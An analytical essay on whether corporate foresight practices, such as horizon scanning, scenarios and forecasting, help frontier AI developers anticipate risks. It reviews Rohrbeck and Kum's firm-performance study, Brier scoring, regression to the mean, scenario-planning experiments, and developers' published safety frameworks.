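# Does organised foresight help AI developers anticipate the risks of their own systems?

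## What organised foresight is, and what would count as success

Corporate foresight is the set of practices a firm uses to notice change early, work out what it could mean and test responses. The field dates from the 1950s. *The Historical background of Corporate Foresight* (Rohrbeck, 2021) traces it to two schools. In France, the philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger wanted decision-makers to do the thinking themselves, using simple methods. At the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Herman Kahn gave the work to expert analysts, who used more elaborate methods. Interest widened after planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used scenarios, which are several different stories of how the future could go. By Rohrbeck's account, this left Shell the only major oil company prepared for the oil crisis of the 1970s. According to *Corporate foresight* (Marinković, Al-Tabbaa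 and colleagues, 2022), a review of 73 empirical articles, most of the work until the early 1990s was numerical prediction. Since then, firms have used a wider mix of tools across departments and ranks.

Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have built foresight routines. They use them to look for dangers more than for markets. Staff try to work out what the next model will be able to do, who could use it to cause harm, and whether protections will exist by then. Judging whether these routines improve anticipation is harder than showing that they exist, and requires definitions and a way to measure success.

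### Three steps, and what makes them an institution

*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) divides foresight into perceiving, prospecting and probing. The study compared European firms' foresight with their later results.

Perceiving is the search for whatever drives change around the firm. Its usual method is horizon scanning, which the British Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* defines as systematically examining information to identify threats, emerging issues and opportunities. Prospecting means working out what the findings imply, by writing scenarios, drawing analogies, or describing a future state and reasoning backwards to the steps that would lead there. Probing means trying a response at small scale, through a prototype, a research project or a consumer test, before the firm commits to it.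 A carmaker might notice that batteries are getting cheaper (perceiving), work out the price at which electric cars would undercut petrol ones (prospecting), and lease out a few hundred electric cars to see how people use them (probing).

Rohrbeck and Kum rate each firm from 1 to 4 on every step and take the lowest rating as its overall maturity. A firm rated 4 for perceiving, 4 for prospecting and 1 for probing therefore scores 1 overall. They assume, rather than find, that the weakest step limits the whole process. The assumption seems about right for safety, since a company that spots a threat and analyses it well but tries nothing in response is hardly safer than one that never looked.

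Their definition of corporate foresight, as a set of practices that "enable firms to attain a superior position in future ...", is less helpful because it makes success a requirement. Practices that failed would not count as foresight, so nobody could ask whether foresight works. The plainer definition at the start of this section leaves that question open.

Foresight in a company becomes institutionalized when it has assigned staff, a schedule and a formal link to decisions, and does not depend on one person's interest. Rohrbeck and Kum looked for such signs by asking managers whether foresight ran continuously and whether it fed into strategy, research and development, and financial control. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a guide for governments, lists five elements: demand from senior people, trained staff, a dedicated unit, embeddedness in the decision process,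 and feedback on earlier work. Embeddedness depends mostly on timing, since even a good study cannot influence a budget that was settled a month earlier.

An aircraft producer in Rohrbeck and Kum's sample carried out general market research but had no systematic way of bringing the results into strategy, and it got nothing tangible from foresight beyond the documentation. That comes close to a ritual, meaning a foresight practice that continues, with its paperwork, although its findings could not change any decision. The opposite danger is that a foresight unit tied too closely to present priorities stops raising possibilities its superiors would rather not hear, which is why the OECD advises governments to give such units some autonomy. An AI developer has the same problem when the people who look for danger report to the people who want to release the model.

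### Forecasts, risk management and product tests

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. The OECD guide separates it sharply from foresight. A forecaster tries to predict the one correct future, while foresight staff describe several plausible futures and ask which policies would work in all of them. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* contains 25 possible disruptions for the years 2030 to 2050, explicitly presented as hypothetical developments rather than predictions. Nothing that happens could prove the list wrong, so the only way to judge it is by what people did after reading it. The OECD's separation is also too strict for AI developers. A company needs some idea of when it will need a safeguard to decide when to start building it, so forecasting should be one of the tools used in foresight.

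Risk management is an older discipline than foresight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing how likely and how severe they are, evaluating whether they are acceptable, and mitigating those that are not. Planning includes specifying what the system is for, who will use it and where. A maker of insulin pumps can do that, but a frontier developer mostly can't, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose and much of its use comes through deployers, organisations that build a product or service on a model, often one made by someone else. Ziosi and colleagues add that most AI-specific standards were written for narrow systems and that the science is still unsettled. Foresight covers the period when it is still unclear which risks to consider, and risk management can take over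 once somebody has described the danger.

A test of a finished model measures what the model does today under the conditions of the test. Even this involves a small prediction. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), OpenAI says it treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better prompting and surrounding software can later draw more out of the same model. Testing becomes foresight in the full sense when a developer uses the result to prepare for a model that does not yet exist.

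### How a frontier developer looks ahead

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, that call for stronger safeguards. An early-warning test is set below the threshold, so passing it is a sign that a model is close to the threshold. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

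Some of this is no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define risk tiers, including at least one that the current model has not reached, which in effect requires them to describe a danger before it arises.

Each threshold is based on a threat model, a written account of who or what could cause a harm, the steps they would take, and what they would need. A threat model for cyberattacks might name a small criminal group, list the steps from finding a flaw in a company's software to staying undetected inside its network, and mark the steps the group could not manage without help. The developer can then test whether its AI model could provide that help. METR found that the three most common threat models were help with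 biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The first two concern misuse, where people use an AI model to cause harm on purpose.

OpenAI's process shows how the parts fit together. Staff use internal research and information from outside experts and government agencies to list risks of severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The four current entries are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for all of these except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. Before a release, largely automated tests check whether the model reaches preset scores. A low score can help rule out a danger. Since a high score doesn't establish one, OpenAI also uses other evidence, including red-teaming,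 in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses before others do. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

The public sees part of the result in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. In each report, the company sets out the threat models, the evidence, the protections and an overall judgement of risk. It also reviews whether certain decisions since the last report to use new models inside the company still look reasonable. The chief executive and a designated Responsible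 Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. The policy therefore institutionalizes foresight on paper, with staff, a schedule, a link to decisions and some feedback, but it can't show whether a finding has ever changed what those two people did.

Threat models also cover only the harms that somebody has imagined, so they can miss emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear in a new model although nobody deliberately trained for them or predicted them from earlier models. Searching for unknown risks is the hardest part of foresight to do on a schedule. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that OpenAI took on this search, along with forecasting, in the first version of its framework in December 2023.

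One large difference from ordinary corporate foresight is that an AI developer is forecasting its own product. Shell's planners watched American oil reserves and the West's relations with the oil-exporting countries, which Shell did not control, and the company could not postpone an embargo if a warning came late. A developer has private information about its next model, including results from smaller and unfinished versions. It also has some say over the release date, so it can hold the model back if a warning comes late.

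The developer's closeness to the system also causes problems. A developer that expects a dangerous ability may change the training or postpone it, and then nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The people who judge the danger also work for a company that gains from a reassuring answer. And the developer has only partial control, because competitors are building similar models. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor is close, Anthropic commits to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it may pause in other circumstances but does not commit to doing so.

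Business researchers usually judge foresight by whether the firm did better. A firm that fails to foresee a shift in its market loses its own money, but when an AI developer fails to foresee an attack carried out with its model, most of the loss falls on people outside the company. A foresight method that is good at protecting profits may therefore not be good at protecting those people.

### Four tests of anticipation

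"They saw it coming" can mean several things, and four questions pull them apart.

1. Did the developer name the risk beforehand?
2. Did it attach a date or a probability?
3. Were safeguards ready when the risk arrived?
4. Did a decision change because of the warning?

A developer can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Suppose a company writes in January that its models may soon help criminals break into networks. In June it releases a model that can, and in September it finishes the filter that blocks such requests. The company named the risk but gave no date, and its safeguard was three months late. If the January warning led it to speed up work on the filter, the warning still changed a decision.

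Readiness depends on lead time, the time between a usable warning and the arrival of what it warns about. In AI, lead time depends partly on whether the company is willing to delay a model's release. If a filter takes six months to build, a warning two months ahead is of little use unless the company holds the model back for the other four.

In its first year under a safety framework, Anthropic had identified a risk but could not confidently estimate how far off it was. The original policy called for a buffer of sixfold scaling. In an October 2024 review, recorded in its public change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

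Where a developer does give probabilities, there is a standard way to grade them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a forecaster calls 10% likely, about one in ten should occur. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades single forecasts as well. Take the stated probability *p*, write *o* = 1 if the event happened and *o* = 0 if it did not, and square the difference:

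score = (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

One dramatic hit or miss is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. They score 0.81 and 0.16, and lower is better, so the second person did better on that event. But if each had given that same probability to ten such events, and only this one happened, the first would average (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.09 and the second (0.16 + 9 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.34.

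Calibration is also not enough by itself. If ten of twenty events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 90% for ten of the events, nine of which happen, and 10% for the rest, one of which happens. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she gets a better score, 0.09, because she separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. A developer needs this second kind of forecast to decide which safeguard to build first.

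The Brier score has two weaknesses here. It penalises a missed danger and a false alarm equally. A 10% forecast for something that happens scores 0.81, and so does a 90% forecast for something that does not. Few people would call those errors equal when the danger is a mass-casualty attack. The score also barely distinguishes between low probabilities. If a catastrophe does not occur, a forecast of one in a hundred scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a thousand scores 0.000001. Both scores look excellent, although one forecast is ten times the other. The Brier score therefore suits questions that come up often and resolve soon, such as whether a model will reach a certain test result by June, but is of little use for a single disaster that may never happen.

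### Where the score misleads

The OECD calls the evaluation of foresight inherently difficult because evaluators have to put a value on crises that did not happen. For example, a developer might forecast an 80% chance that criminals will carry out a serious attack with its next model within a year if it adds no new safeguards. It then adds safeguards, and no attack comes. If the forecast is simply counted as a miss, its Brier score is 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 a coin flip would get (lower is better). But the forecast only applied if the developer added no safeguards, so the absence of an attack doesn't show that it was wrong.

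A forecaster who was wrong could use the same defence, so a developer needs evidence beyond the absence of harm that year to claim the credit. It can test a version of the model without the safeguards, count the serious attempts that the safeguards blocked, or look at what people did with a comparable model that lacked them. None of this is conclusive, since some of the blocked attempts would have failed anyway.

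Precaution also makes the record harder to interpret. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. That may well be sensible, but it means that an announcement that a model has crossed a threshold is not always a claim about what the model can do, and should not be scored as one.

Other predictions, such as "AI could transform cybercrime", are too vague to be proved wrong. Careful documents can be vague too. In February 2026 Anthropic defined one of its thresholds partly by whether AI could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance, or only doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. For about five weeks, two honest readers could have disagreed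 about whether the same model had reached the threshold. In April, Anthropic reworded the passage to make clear that it meant the rate of progress. The current policy gives an example in which a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale and a year at double speed brings about an 81-fold gain, because two years of growth multiply.

A useful check on a prediction is whether two informed strangers, reading it after its date has passed, would agree on whether it came true. Developers have a partial excuse for making predictions that fail this check. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in great detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. A precise test chosen two years in advance may measure the wrong thing. But a company that keeps its predictions vague to stay flexible cannot later show that it was right.

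Hindsight bias leads people judging a forecast after the event to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. After an incident, somebody will find a line in an old memo that seems to foretell it. The remedy is to use only documents dated before the event and to count the warnings that came to nothing along with the one that came true. A developer that lists a hundred risks will have named nearly anything that goes wrong, so it deserves less credit for a correct warning than one that listed five. The Shell story needs some of the same caution, because Rohrbeck tells it decades later, on the website of a consultancy that sells foresight, and reports the success without saying how many scenarios led nowhere.

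### The argument for organised foresight

The case that these routines help AI developers anticipate the risks of their own systems rests on four premises.

1. Organised foresight improves anticipation in firms generally.
2. Its methods work on AI systems.
3. The warnings come early enough for someone to prepare.
4. Developers act on the warnings.

The premise about ordinary firms matters less than the other three, because their record is only indirect evidence. An AI company can run experiments on its own half-finished product, so foresight might help it even if it had never helped a carmaker. AI models might also change too fast for foresight to work, even if it had helped every carmaker. The other three premises must all hold, because if any one fails, the outcome is much the same as it would have been without foresight. To use invented numbers, if the methods pick up 80% of the serious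 risks, 60% of those warnings come in time, and developers act on 75% of the timely ones, then developers are prepared for only 36% of the serious risks (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75), although no single step looks bad.

People who disagree about foresight at AI companies are often talking about different premises. Someone impressed by the detail of the threat models is thinking about premise 2, while someone who replies that the companies will release their models anyway is talking about premise 4, and both may be right. The 36% would also need a baseline for comparison. A developer with no foresight routine still employs people who worry about its models, and some of them would have raised the same alarm anyway. Only the warnings and responses that would not have happened without the routine count as its successes.

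## Whether firms that practise foresight do better years later

The benefits of foresight are hard to measure because they appear, if at all, only years after a firm pays for it, when competitors, recessions and changes of management have also affected the firm's results. Many researchers have therefore settled for studying single firms. One study that Rohrbeck and Kum cite describes how Charles Merrill used foresight to create the "financial supermarket". Like the Shell story, it can't show how often foresight fails. An earlier survey by Rohrbeck and a colleague covered 77 firms, but only at a single point in time.

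Rohrbeck and Kum measured firms' foresight in 2008 and looked up the same firms' performance in 2015. They knew of no earlier study that had done this with a large set of firms. Their study is the most direct test of whether organised foresight helps firms in general, but its findings are less impressive than they look because of how they were produced.

### How the study scored foresight

Rohrbeck and Kum scored each firm's need for foresight as well as the maturity of its practices, because some firms need foresight more than others. They compare this to quick reflexes, which matter more in table tennis than in chess.

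A manager at each firm answered 45 questions, most of them on a five-point scale. Ten concerned need. Some of these covered complexity, such as whether the firm has many competitors, and the rest covered volatility, such as how well anyone can estimate the speed of technological change in the industry. The other 35 questions concerned perceiving, prospecting and probing. Rohrbeck and Kum averaged the answers on each of the five scales and converted each average to a level: 1 for an average below 2, 2 for an average from 2 up to 3, 3 for an average from 3 up to 4, and 4 for anything higher. The lowest of the three maturity levels counts as the firm's maturity, but for need the higher level counts:

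need = max(complexity, volatility)

Rohrbeck and Kum set a firm's need for foresight at the higher of its complexity and volatility levels, because either can create a need on its own. Their example is a carmaker facing the arrival of electric cars. It has few rivals and can easily identify them, so its complexity is level 1, but the technology is changing unpredictably, so its volatility is level 4. The maximum puts its need at level 4, whereas an average would make it moderate.

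Rohrbeck and Kum call a firm vigilant if its maturity equals its need, vulnerable if its maturity is one level too low, and in danger if it is two or more levels too low. They call a firm whose maturity exceeds its need neurotic, a term they took from earlier work on firms that scan their surroundings more widely than necessary.

Small differences in the answers can move a firm from one class to another. Suppose a firm averages 4.2 for perceiving, 3.4 for prospecting and 2.75 for probing. Those averages convert to levels 4, 3 and 2, so its maturity is 2. If its need is 3, it is classed as vulnerable. If the manager had scored three of the twelve probing questions one point higher, the probing average would have been 3.0 and the firm would have been classed as vigilant.

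A vigilant firm also doesn't necessarily do much foresight, since a firm with a need of 1 and a maturity of 1 counts as vigilant. Of the 83 firms whose answers Rohrbeck and Kum could use, 36% (30 firms) were vigilant but only 29% (24 firms) had a maturity of 3 or 4, so at least six vigilant firms had a maturity of 1 or 2. Rohrbeck and Kum tested whether firms do better when their foresight matches their surroundings, and they reported no separate results for firms that simply did more foresight.

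### From 467 firms to 42

In autumn 2008, Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 firms to take part, seeking European multinationals with revenues above €100 million that already practised corporate foresight. The study therefore compares firms with better and worse foresight and has no group without any. Of the firms invited, 135 took part, but Rohrbeck and Kum dropped 52 for incomplete or inconsistent answers, leaving 83. They found 2015 profit figures for 70 of the 83 in a commercial database. Only 42 of those 70 were publicly listed, so the results on market value come from 9% of the firms invited.

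Vigilant firms seem to have dropped out of the sample at a higher rate than the others. There were 30 in 2008, but in the later analysis of which firms rose and fell, one vigilant firm makes up 5% of the group, which means only 20 remained. A third of the vigilant firms are therefore missing, compared with 16% of the whole sample. Rohrbeck and Kum do not explain the difference. If the missing firms had failed or merged after bad years, the remaining 20 would make the group's performance look better than it was.

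### Results in 2015

Rohrbeck and Kum compared each firm with others in its industry. They called the most profitable fifth outperformers and the least profitable fifth underperformers. In 2015, vigilant firms made up 63% of the outperformers and 24% of the underperformers. No outperformers were classed as neurotic or in danger.

They also tracked how firms had moved between the top, middle and bottom groups since 2008. Of the vigilant firms, 40% had moved up, 55% stayed where they were and 5% moved down. Of the deficient firms (the other three classes), only 9% had moved up. The table gives the averages for each class, as they appear in the article and in slides by Rohrbeck (2018).

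| Class in 2008 | Maturity compared with need | Average profitability, 2015 | Growth in market value, 2008 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 16% | 75% |
| Vulnerable | One level too low | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | Two or more levels too low | 9% | −1% |
| Neurotic | Higher | 10% | −6% |
| All firms | | 12% | 25% |

The article's conclusion reports that vigilant firms had 33% higher profitability and 200% higher growth in market value. This means their profitability was four percentage points above the average and their market value grew three times as fast. But the growth figure starts from the 2008 collapse in share prices, so the firms whose shares had fallen furthest had the most to regain, regardless of what their planners did.

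Publicity for the study was less careful than the article. *Ways to take action*, a web page from the French business school EDHEC, quotes Rohrbeck as saying the study "clearly demonstrates" that companies benefit greatly from preparing systematically. The page also describes the growth in market value of two classes of firms as more than 100% below the company average, but the article compares them with the vigilant firms.

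### The case for the five tests

A correlation between foresight and profit could have several causes, so Rohrbeck and Kum ran five tests. First, they ranked firms within their own industries, so that a firm would not look successful merely because its industry was profitable. Second, they checked whether vigilant firms had already been more profitable in 2008. Third, they followed each firm's movement between the groups. Fourth, they searched interviews, public sources and research reports for signs of how foresight might have led to profits. Fifth, they calculated averages to measure the size of the advantage.

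The check on 2008 is the most useful of these. The outperformers of 2008 were less well prepared than the underperformers. If vigilant firms had simply been well run, they should have been more profitable from the start. The result also makes it less likely that managers, who were rating their own firms, rated foresight highly just because their company was successful, since that would have made the profitable firms of 2008 look well prepared. The managers had no influence over the profit figures, which came from a database seven years later.

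The other tests add less evidence than separate studies would, because they all use the same firms and the same 2008 ratings. For the fourth test, Rohrbeck and Kum selected only firms that fit their prediction: ten vigilant firms that reached or kept a place at the top, and five deficient firms that ended at the bottom. They did not examine the vigilant firm that fell or the deficient firms that rose. They accept that these cases can't establish causation.

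They also treated any difference above 15%, which is only three firms in a group of 20, as significant without calculating how often chance would produce one. Still, chance is probably not the main problem. The published percentages are consistent with ten of 16 outperformers and four of 17 underperformers having been vigilant. If vigilance were unrelated to later profits, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. That would be fairly good evidence for foresight if the vigilant firms had otherwise been like the others, but they had started from a worse position.

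### Regression to the mean

Firms that do unusually badly in one year tend to do less badly later even if nobody changes anything, because part of any bad year is bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Take a firm's profitability *P*, measured from its industry's average, and divide it into a lasting part *q* and a temporary part *e*:

*P* = *q* + *e*

If the luck of 2008 has nothing to do with the luck of 2015, the best simple guess for the later year is

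expected *P*(2015) = *r* × *P*(2008), where *r* = var(*q*) ÷ (var(*q*) + var(*e*))

Here var means variance, which measures how much something differs between firms, and *r* is the share of those differences that lasts. If *r* is one half, a firm that was ten points below its industry in 2008 should be about five points below in 2015, even without help from foresight.

The firms that were better prepared in 2008 were performing worse at the time, so some of them were likely to rise anyway. Deficient firms more often started in the top performance group, and firms there can't move up. Some of the gap between 40% and 9% would therefore have appeared even if foresight had no effect.

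The published cases allow a rough check on whether regression to the mean may have contributed to the firms' gains. Eight of the 20 vigilant firms rose. Four moved from the middle group to the top and two from the bottom to the top, so the other two must have moved from the bottom to the middle. Half of the firms that rose therefore started in the bottom fifth of their industry, where regression to the mean has the strongest effect.

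This objection is an inference from Rohrbeck and Kum's figures, and nobody appears to have published it or replied to it. It also explains only part of the result, because regression to the mean brings a group back towards the average but not past it. Vigilant firms were about a third of the sample but later made up ten of the 16 outperformers.

Something else must have lifted them that far. It may have been foresight, or something else struggling firms do when they start to worry about the future. Rohrbeck and Kum cite research finding that firms expecting disappointing returns spend more on research and development. If the vigilant firms of 2008 were also developing more products, cutting costs or replacing managers, any of these could have produced the later profits. Rohrbeck and Kum recommend that future studies use larger samples and control for research spending and past performance.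 Controlling for past performance would largely settle the question of regression to the mean.

### Firms with more foresight than they needed

The neurotic firms did about as badly as the firms with too little foresight, and had the worst results for market value. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that managers who concentrate on the distant future neglect the present, or that such firms fail to carry out their plans. Both explanations are plausible, but only about 13 of the original 83 firms were neurotic, and fewer of those had results for 2015.

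The scoring may also have contributed. A firm counted as neurotic if its lowest maturity level was above its highest need level. A manager who rated every aspect of the firm's foresight generously could easily have produced that pattern.

The result gives little reason to think that an AI developer could do too much foresight. A frontier developer would very likely score 4 for volatility. The scale stops at 4, so a firm with a need of 4 cannot be classed as "neurotic" (doing more foresight than it needs), however much it does.

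### Profit is not anticipation

The bigger difficulty is that Rohrbeck and Kum did not ask managers in 2008 what they expected to happen by 2015, so there is no way to tell whether vigilant firms foresaw more than others. The successes they list include sugar-free chocolate, a better-tasting pet food and apps for detecting malaria, all of which were good guesses about what customers would want. The closest example of a missed disruption is a chemical supplier that earned 40% of its revenue from graphite electrodes and did not foresee that these would become a commodity.

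A firm can also make money without anticipating anything. *Foresight, cognition, and long-term performance* (Vecchiato, Favato and colleagues, 2020) describes a "learning school" of business strategy, whose followers advise firms to predict as little as possible and respond quickly to events. A firm that moves late can copy the pioneer's product, avoid much of the research cost and wait to see what customers buy. A firm can also see a change coming and not act. In both cases, profits are a poor measure of anticipation. Waiting to learn from events is also a much better plan for a firm choosing a product than for a developer whose model might help someone carry out an attack.

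Economists have come closer to measuring anticipation itself by comparing firms' forecasts with what happened. *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy* (Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) uses an annual Japanese government survey in which about 1,000 listed firms a year forecast national economic growth between 1989 and 2015. Firms whose forecasts were less accurate, whether too high or too low, went on to earn lower profits. In the paper's model for explaining this, firms hire and invest too much when they overestimate growth and too little when they underestimate it. The effects were strongest in firms whose business depends heavily on the state of the economy.

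This design avoids several weaknesses of the foresight study. All the firms forecast the same number, so firms in stable trades did not have an easier question. Tanaka and colleagues could also compare each firm with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as generally good management. The link between accuracy and profit remained. But they studied forecasts of one familiar number a year ahead, and their evidence doesn't show whether a foresight unit makes firms more accurate.

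Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?*, combined surveys from 2017 and 2020 covering more than 20,000 British firms. They scored each firm on ordinary management, meaning whether it monitors its performance, sets targets and rewards people for meeting them. Firms at the 90th percentile of management scores forecast their own sales growth with errors 3.5 percentage points smaller than firms at the 10th percentile, where the average error across firms was 17.4 points. For national economic growth, the difference was only 0.28 points, against an average error of 5.94.

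Bloom and colleagues also found that firms with smaller forecast errors were more likely to survive until 2022 and had better employment growth. They say that these are correlations and that they can't separate cause from effect. The timing of the surveys may also explain part of the result for economic growth. One survey followed the Brexit vote and the other followed the first Covid lockdown, and firms on average were too pessimistic. Better-managed firms were more optimistic, which by itself would have made their forecasts more accurate. These two surveys can't show whether better-managed firms would also forecast better when most firms are too optimistic.

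These findings suggest that firms in the foresight study might have scored well on foresight because they were well organised, and forecast well for the same reason, whether or not they used scenarios and trend reports. Several of Rohrbeck and Kum's questions would fit a test of general management, such as whether people share information freely across departments and ranks, and whether they often challenge basic assumptions. The better-prepared firms' poor profits in 2008 are evidence against this explanation, but they are not decisive, since a well-organised firm can still have a bad year.

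Firms also seem to forecast better with practice. *Uncertainty, Imperfect Information, and Expectation Formation over the Firm's Life Cycle*, a working paper on Japanese firms' forecasts of their own sales, found that firms tended to err in the same direction from one year to the next. As they gained experience, their forecasts became more precise and their errors less persistent. A firm learns every year whether its sales forecast was right, but it may face a disruption that threatens its business only once or twice, so it has far less opportunity to learn from mistakes in predicting disruptions.

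### Reviews and critics

Literature reviews do not fill the gap. Marinković and colleagues reviewed 73 articles published in leading business journals between 2000 and 2020, sorting them by firms' motives and tools, the conditions that help or hinder foresight, and the outcomes. Their review summarises the articles in words and does not combine effect sizes, so it can't show how large the benefit is. *Corporate foresight and intellectual capital robustness* (2025) covered work published from 2015 to June 2024, but it focused on links between foresight and firms' intellectual capital (roughly, their knowledge and relationships).

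Vecchiato and colleagues reviewed the literature on long-term performance, using the car industry as an illustration. They found that researchers increasingly emphasise foresight's ability to change managers' mental models, the assumptions managers carry over from past experience. If foresight does this, a scenario could be useful even if it never came true, because it might get managers to consider responses they would otherwise have ignored. The review did not test this theory against firms' results. Experiments on single techniques, such as scenario planning, test it better.

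Some summaries for business readers make stronger claims. *Why corporate foresight matters according to research* (Fergnani and Woeffray, 2023) lists higher firm performance among the benefits, along with more flexible decisions and a greater sense of agency.

Published criticism has focused on the idea of corporate foresight more than on Rohrbeck and Kum's statistics. *Taking the Future More Seriously* criticises academics for treating foresight as a "dynamic capability", a firm's ability to change itself as its surroundings change. It argues that this concept is an ideal that overstates how far firms can manage the future, and that researchers should study what people in firms do about the future in practice. The criticism applies fairly well to the maturity score, which records how closely a manager thinks the firm matches a model of good foresight. A firm could match the model on paper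 but make its important decisions outside its foresight process.

### How large firms use foresight now

*Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight* (Schwarz and Kleine, 2025) reports a survey of 400 senior executives from companies in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed firms. Of these companies, 42% have dedicated foresight units with their own budgets and staff, and another 36% do the work inside existing departments, where it competes with other tasks. While 81% use foresight for operational purposes such as setting goals, only 43% use it for adaptive, long-term strategic planning. About 64% plan three to ten years ahead, and 1.2% plan further.

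Nearly all the executives called foresight highly effective for understanding customers' needs (98%) and identifying possible new customers (99%). The survey did not check these answers against any outcome, so they are better evidence of foresight's reputation among executives than of its results. They also show that large firms value foresight mainly for finding demand.

Foresight is also now too common for researchers to easily compare firms that use it with firms that don't. Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, the German university where Schwarz works, says over 90% of large companies already use foresight methods. Researchers will mostly have to compare firms that do it well with firms that do it badly, as Rohrbeck and Kum did.

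Researchers could now repeat the original comparison with more than twice as many firms and take account of how profitable each one was at the start. Rohrbeck had classified 200 firms from a second survey by August 2018, more than seven years ago, and found a quarter of them vigilant. All Things Innovation's *Institutionalizing Strategic Foresight* (2025), a set of slides on Rohrbeck's research programme, lists that survey and a 2023 study of more than 300 firms, but only one study that followed firms over time.

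## What experiments show about scenarios, horizon scanning and pre-mortems

A comparison between firms, like Rohrbeck and Kum's, can't separate the effect of foresight from everything else a well-run company does. An experiment on a single technique can isolate that technique's effect, at least in principle, because the researcher decides who uses it. But most of these experiments record how people's judgements change over a few hours or days, such as how sure they feel or which option they prefer. These changes are much easier to measure than whether people were right about the future.

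### Scenario planning

The most common scenario-planning method is Intuitive Logics, which *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) breaks into eight stages. A team picks an issue, lists the forces that could affect it, and groups related forces into clusters that each lead to an outcome, such as the price of houses. For each cluster, the team writes down two extreme but plausible outcomes. It then takes the two clusters that are most uncertain and matter most, crosses them to make a two-by-two grid, and writes a story for each square. An AI developer might cross the pace of progress (fast or slow) with access to the strongest models (a few companies or anyone). One of its four stories would then describe fast progress with open access.

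Advocates say that working through several futures loosens managers' assumptions and reduces overconfidence. The best-known test is Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993). MBA students estimated quantities such as a firm's profit margin, and gave a range for each that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a detailed story more likely than one of its parts alone. A vivid account of how a price war halves the margin makes a halved margin seem more likely, so the student widens the range to include it.

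Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because he asked them twice. Wider ranges are not always better, either. Widening improves calibration if a student's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, but if they already contain it 90% of the time, widening makes them less informative without improving calibration.

A later experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, which did have a control group, found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of things like world population after reading scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the students' familiarity with the questions and the earlier experiment's lack of a control group may explain the difference.

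Phadnis and colleagues tested people who make long-term investment decisions for a living. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, where executives, government planners and other specialists judged investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. The agencies had told participants that they would use the results. Each expert gave an opinion in advance, and in two workshops also stated how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the votes.

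At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements by the end of the day, altering the recommendation, their confidence in it, or both. But their average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certain, because some experts became surer and others less sure.

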